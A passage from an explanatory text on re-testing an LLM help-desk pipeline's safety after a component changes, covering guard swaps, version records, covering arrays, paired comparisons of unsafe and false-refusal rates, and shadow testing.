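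After replacing either guard, the maker can therefore calculate the new U and F from stored responses, without generating any new ones. Whether this works depends on the guard's position. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) tested a research assistant that applies a guard at four stages, from the user's request to the final report. With the same base model, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the guard raised the share of harmful cases stopped from 53.6% to 62.5% and the false refusal rate from 3.7% to 5.9%. In such a system, an early guard can change what later stages receive, so the maker has to rerun the whole pipeline.

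Stored results also lose their value if another part has changed since they were collected. The maker needs to record the exact version of every component, the document collection, the queries and the judge. If the provider has updated the base model without notice, the stored responses come from a version the pipeline no longer uses.

The next step is to test the new part with the options of the other settings. A new base model for the help desk forms 18 new pairs, one with each of these options. The old model appears in five rows of the 30-row covering array. Running those five rows with the new model covers all 18 pairs and preserves any pairs of other options that appeared only in those rows. With 400 queries per row, this takes 2,000 responses instead of the 12,000 needed for the full array. The maker should also run every configuration that many customers use, even if it is not in the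 array.

Testing the new model on the same queries as the old one makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that in one configuration the new model gives unsafe responses to 18 queries that the old model handled safely, and safe responses to 6 queries where the old model failed. U rises by 12 out of 400, or 3 percentage points. If the two models were equally safe, each of the 24 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen only 2.3% of the time.

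An overall rate can still hide a serious change in one type of query. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) divides old tests into small groups in which the system behaved similarly and mostly had the same outcome, success or failure. After a change, it runs a few tests from each group, estimates which groups have probably got worse, and tests those first. This found affected groups sooner than testing them in random order. However, Muse and colleagues tested the method on agents that repair software, and it relies on long logs of the agents' actions. A help desk that answers in one step has no such logs, so its maker would have to group queries by type of harm and run some of each.

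Some changes call for a new test of the whole set of configurations:

- The parts run in a different order, or a flag now leads to another attempt instead of a fixed refusal.
- The rerun rows show that the new part helps in some configurations and harms in others. Old results from similar configurations are then a poor guide to the untested ones.
- Several small replacements have accumulated, so that hardly any stored row describes a configuration that customers can still choose.
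- The use of the product has changed so much that the old queries no longer resemble what users ask.

Engineers already follow similar rules for other kinds of failure. *RTP-LLM* (2026) describes how the team behind Alibaba's software for running language models first tests the configurations that a change affects, then runs a broader set before release to check for interactions. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically running a fixed set of important tests after any change to the model, the template, the document ranking or much of the corpus. Such a set is good at detecting when known failures return. But a clean result does not support the 299-query bound, because the bound requires a random sample and developers chose these cases because they were important or had failed before.

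Even a full retest uses queries the maker collected in advance. *RAGOps* (2025) recommends shadow testing, in which the new pipeline processes live queries alongside the old one but users receive only the old one's responses. Its quality measures for complete pipelines concern accuracy and faithfulness to the documents, so the maker would have to add U and F. Harmful queries are rare at a help desk. If one query in a thousand is harmful, the maker would need about 299,000 live queries to collect 299 harmful ones, and would still have to identify them. Shadow testing is more useful for measuring F, because nearly every live query is a harmless request that the new pipeline should answer.
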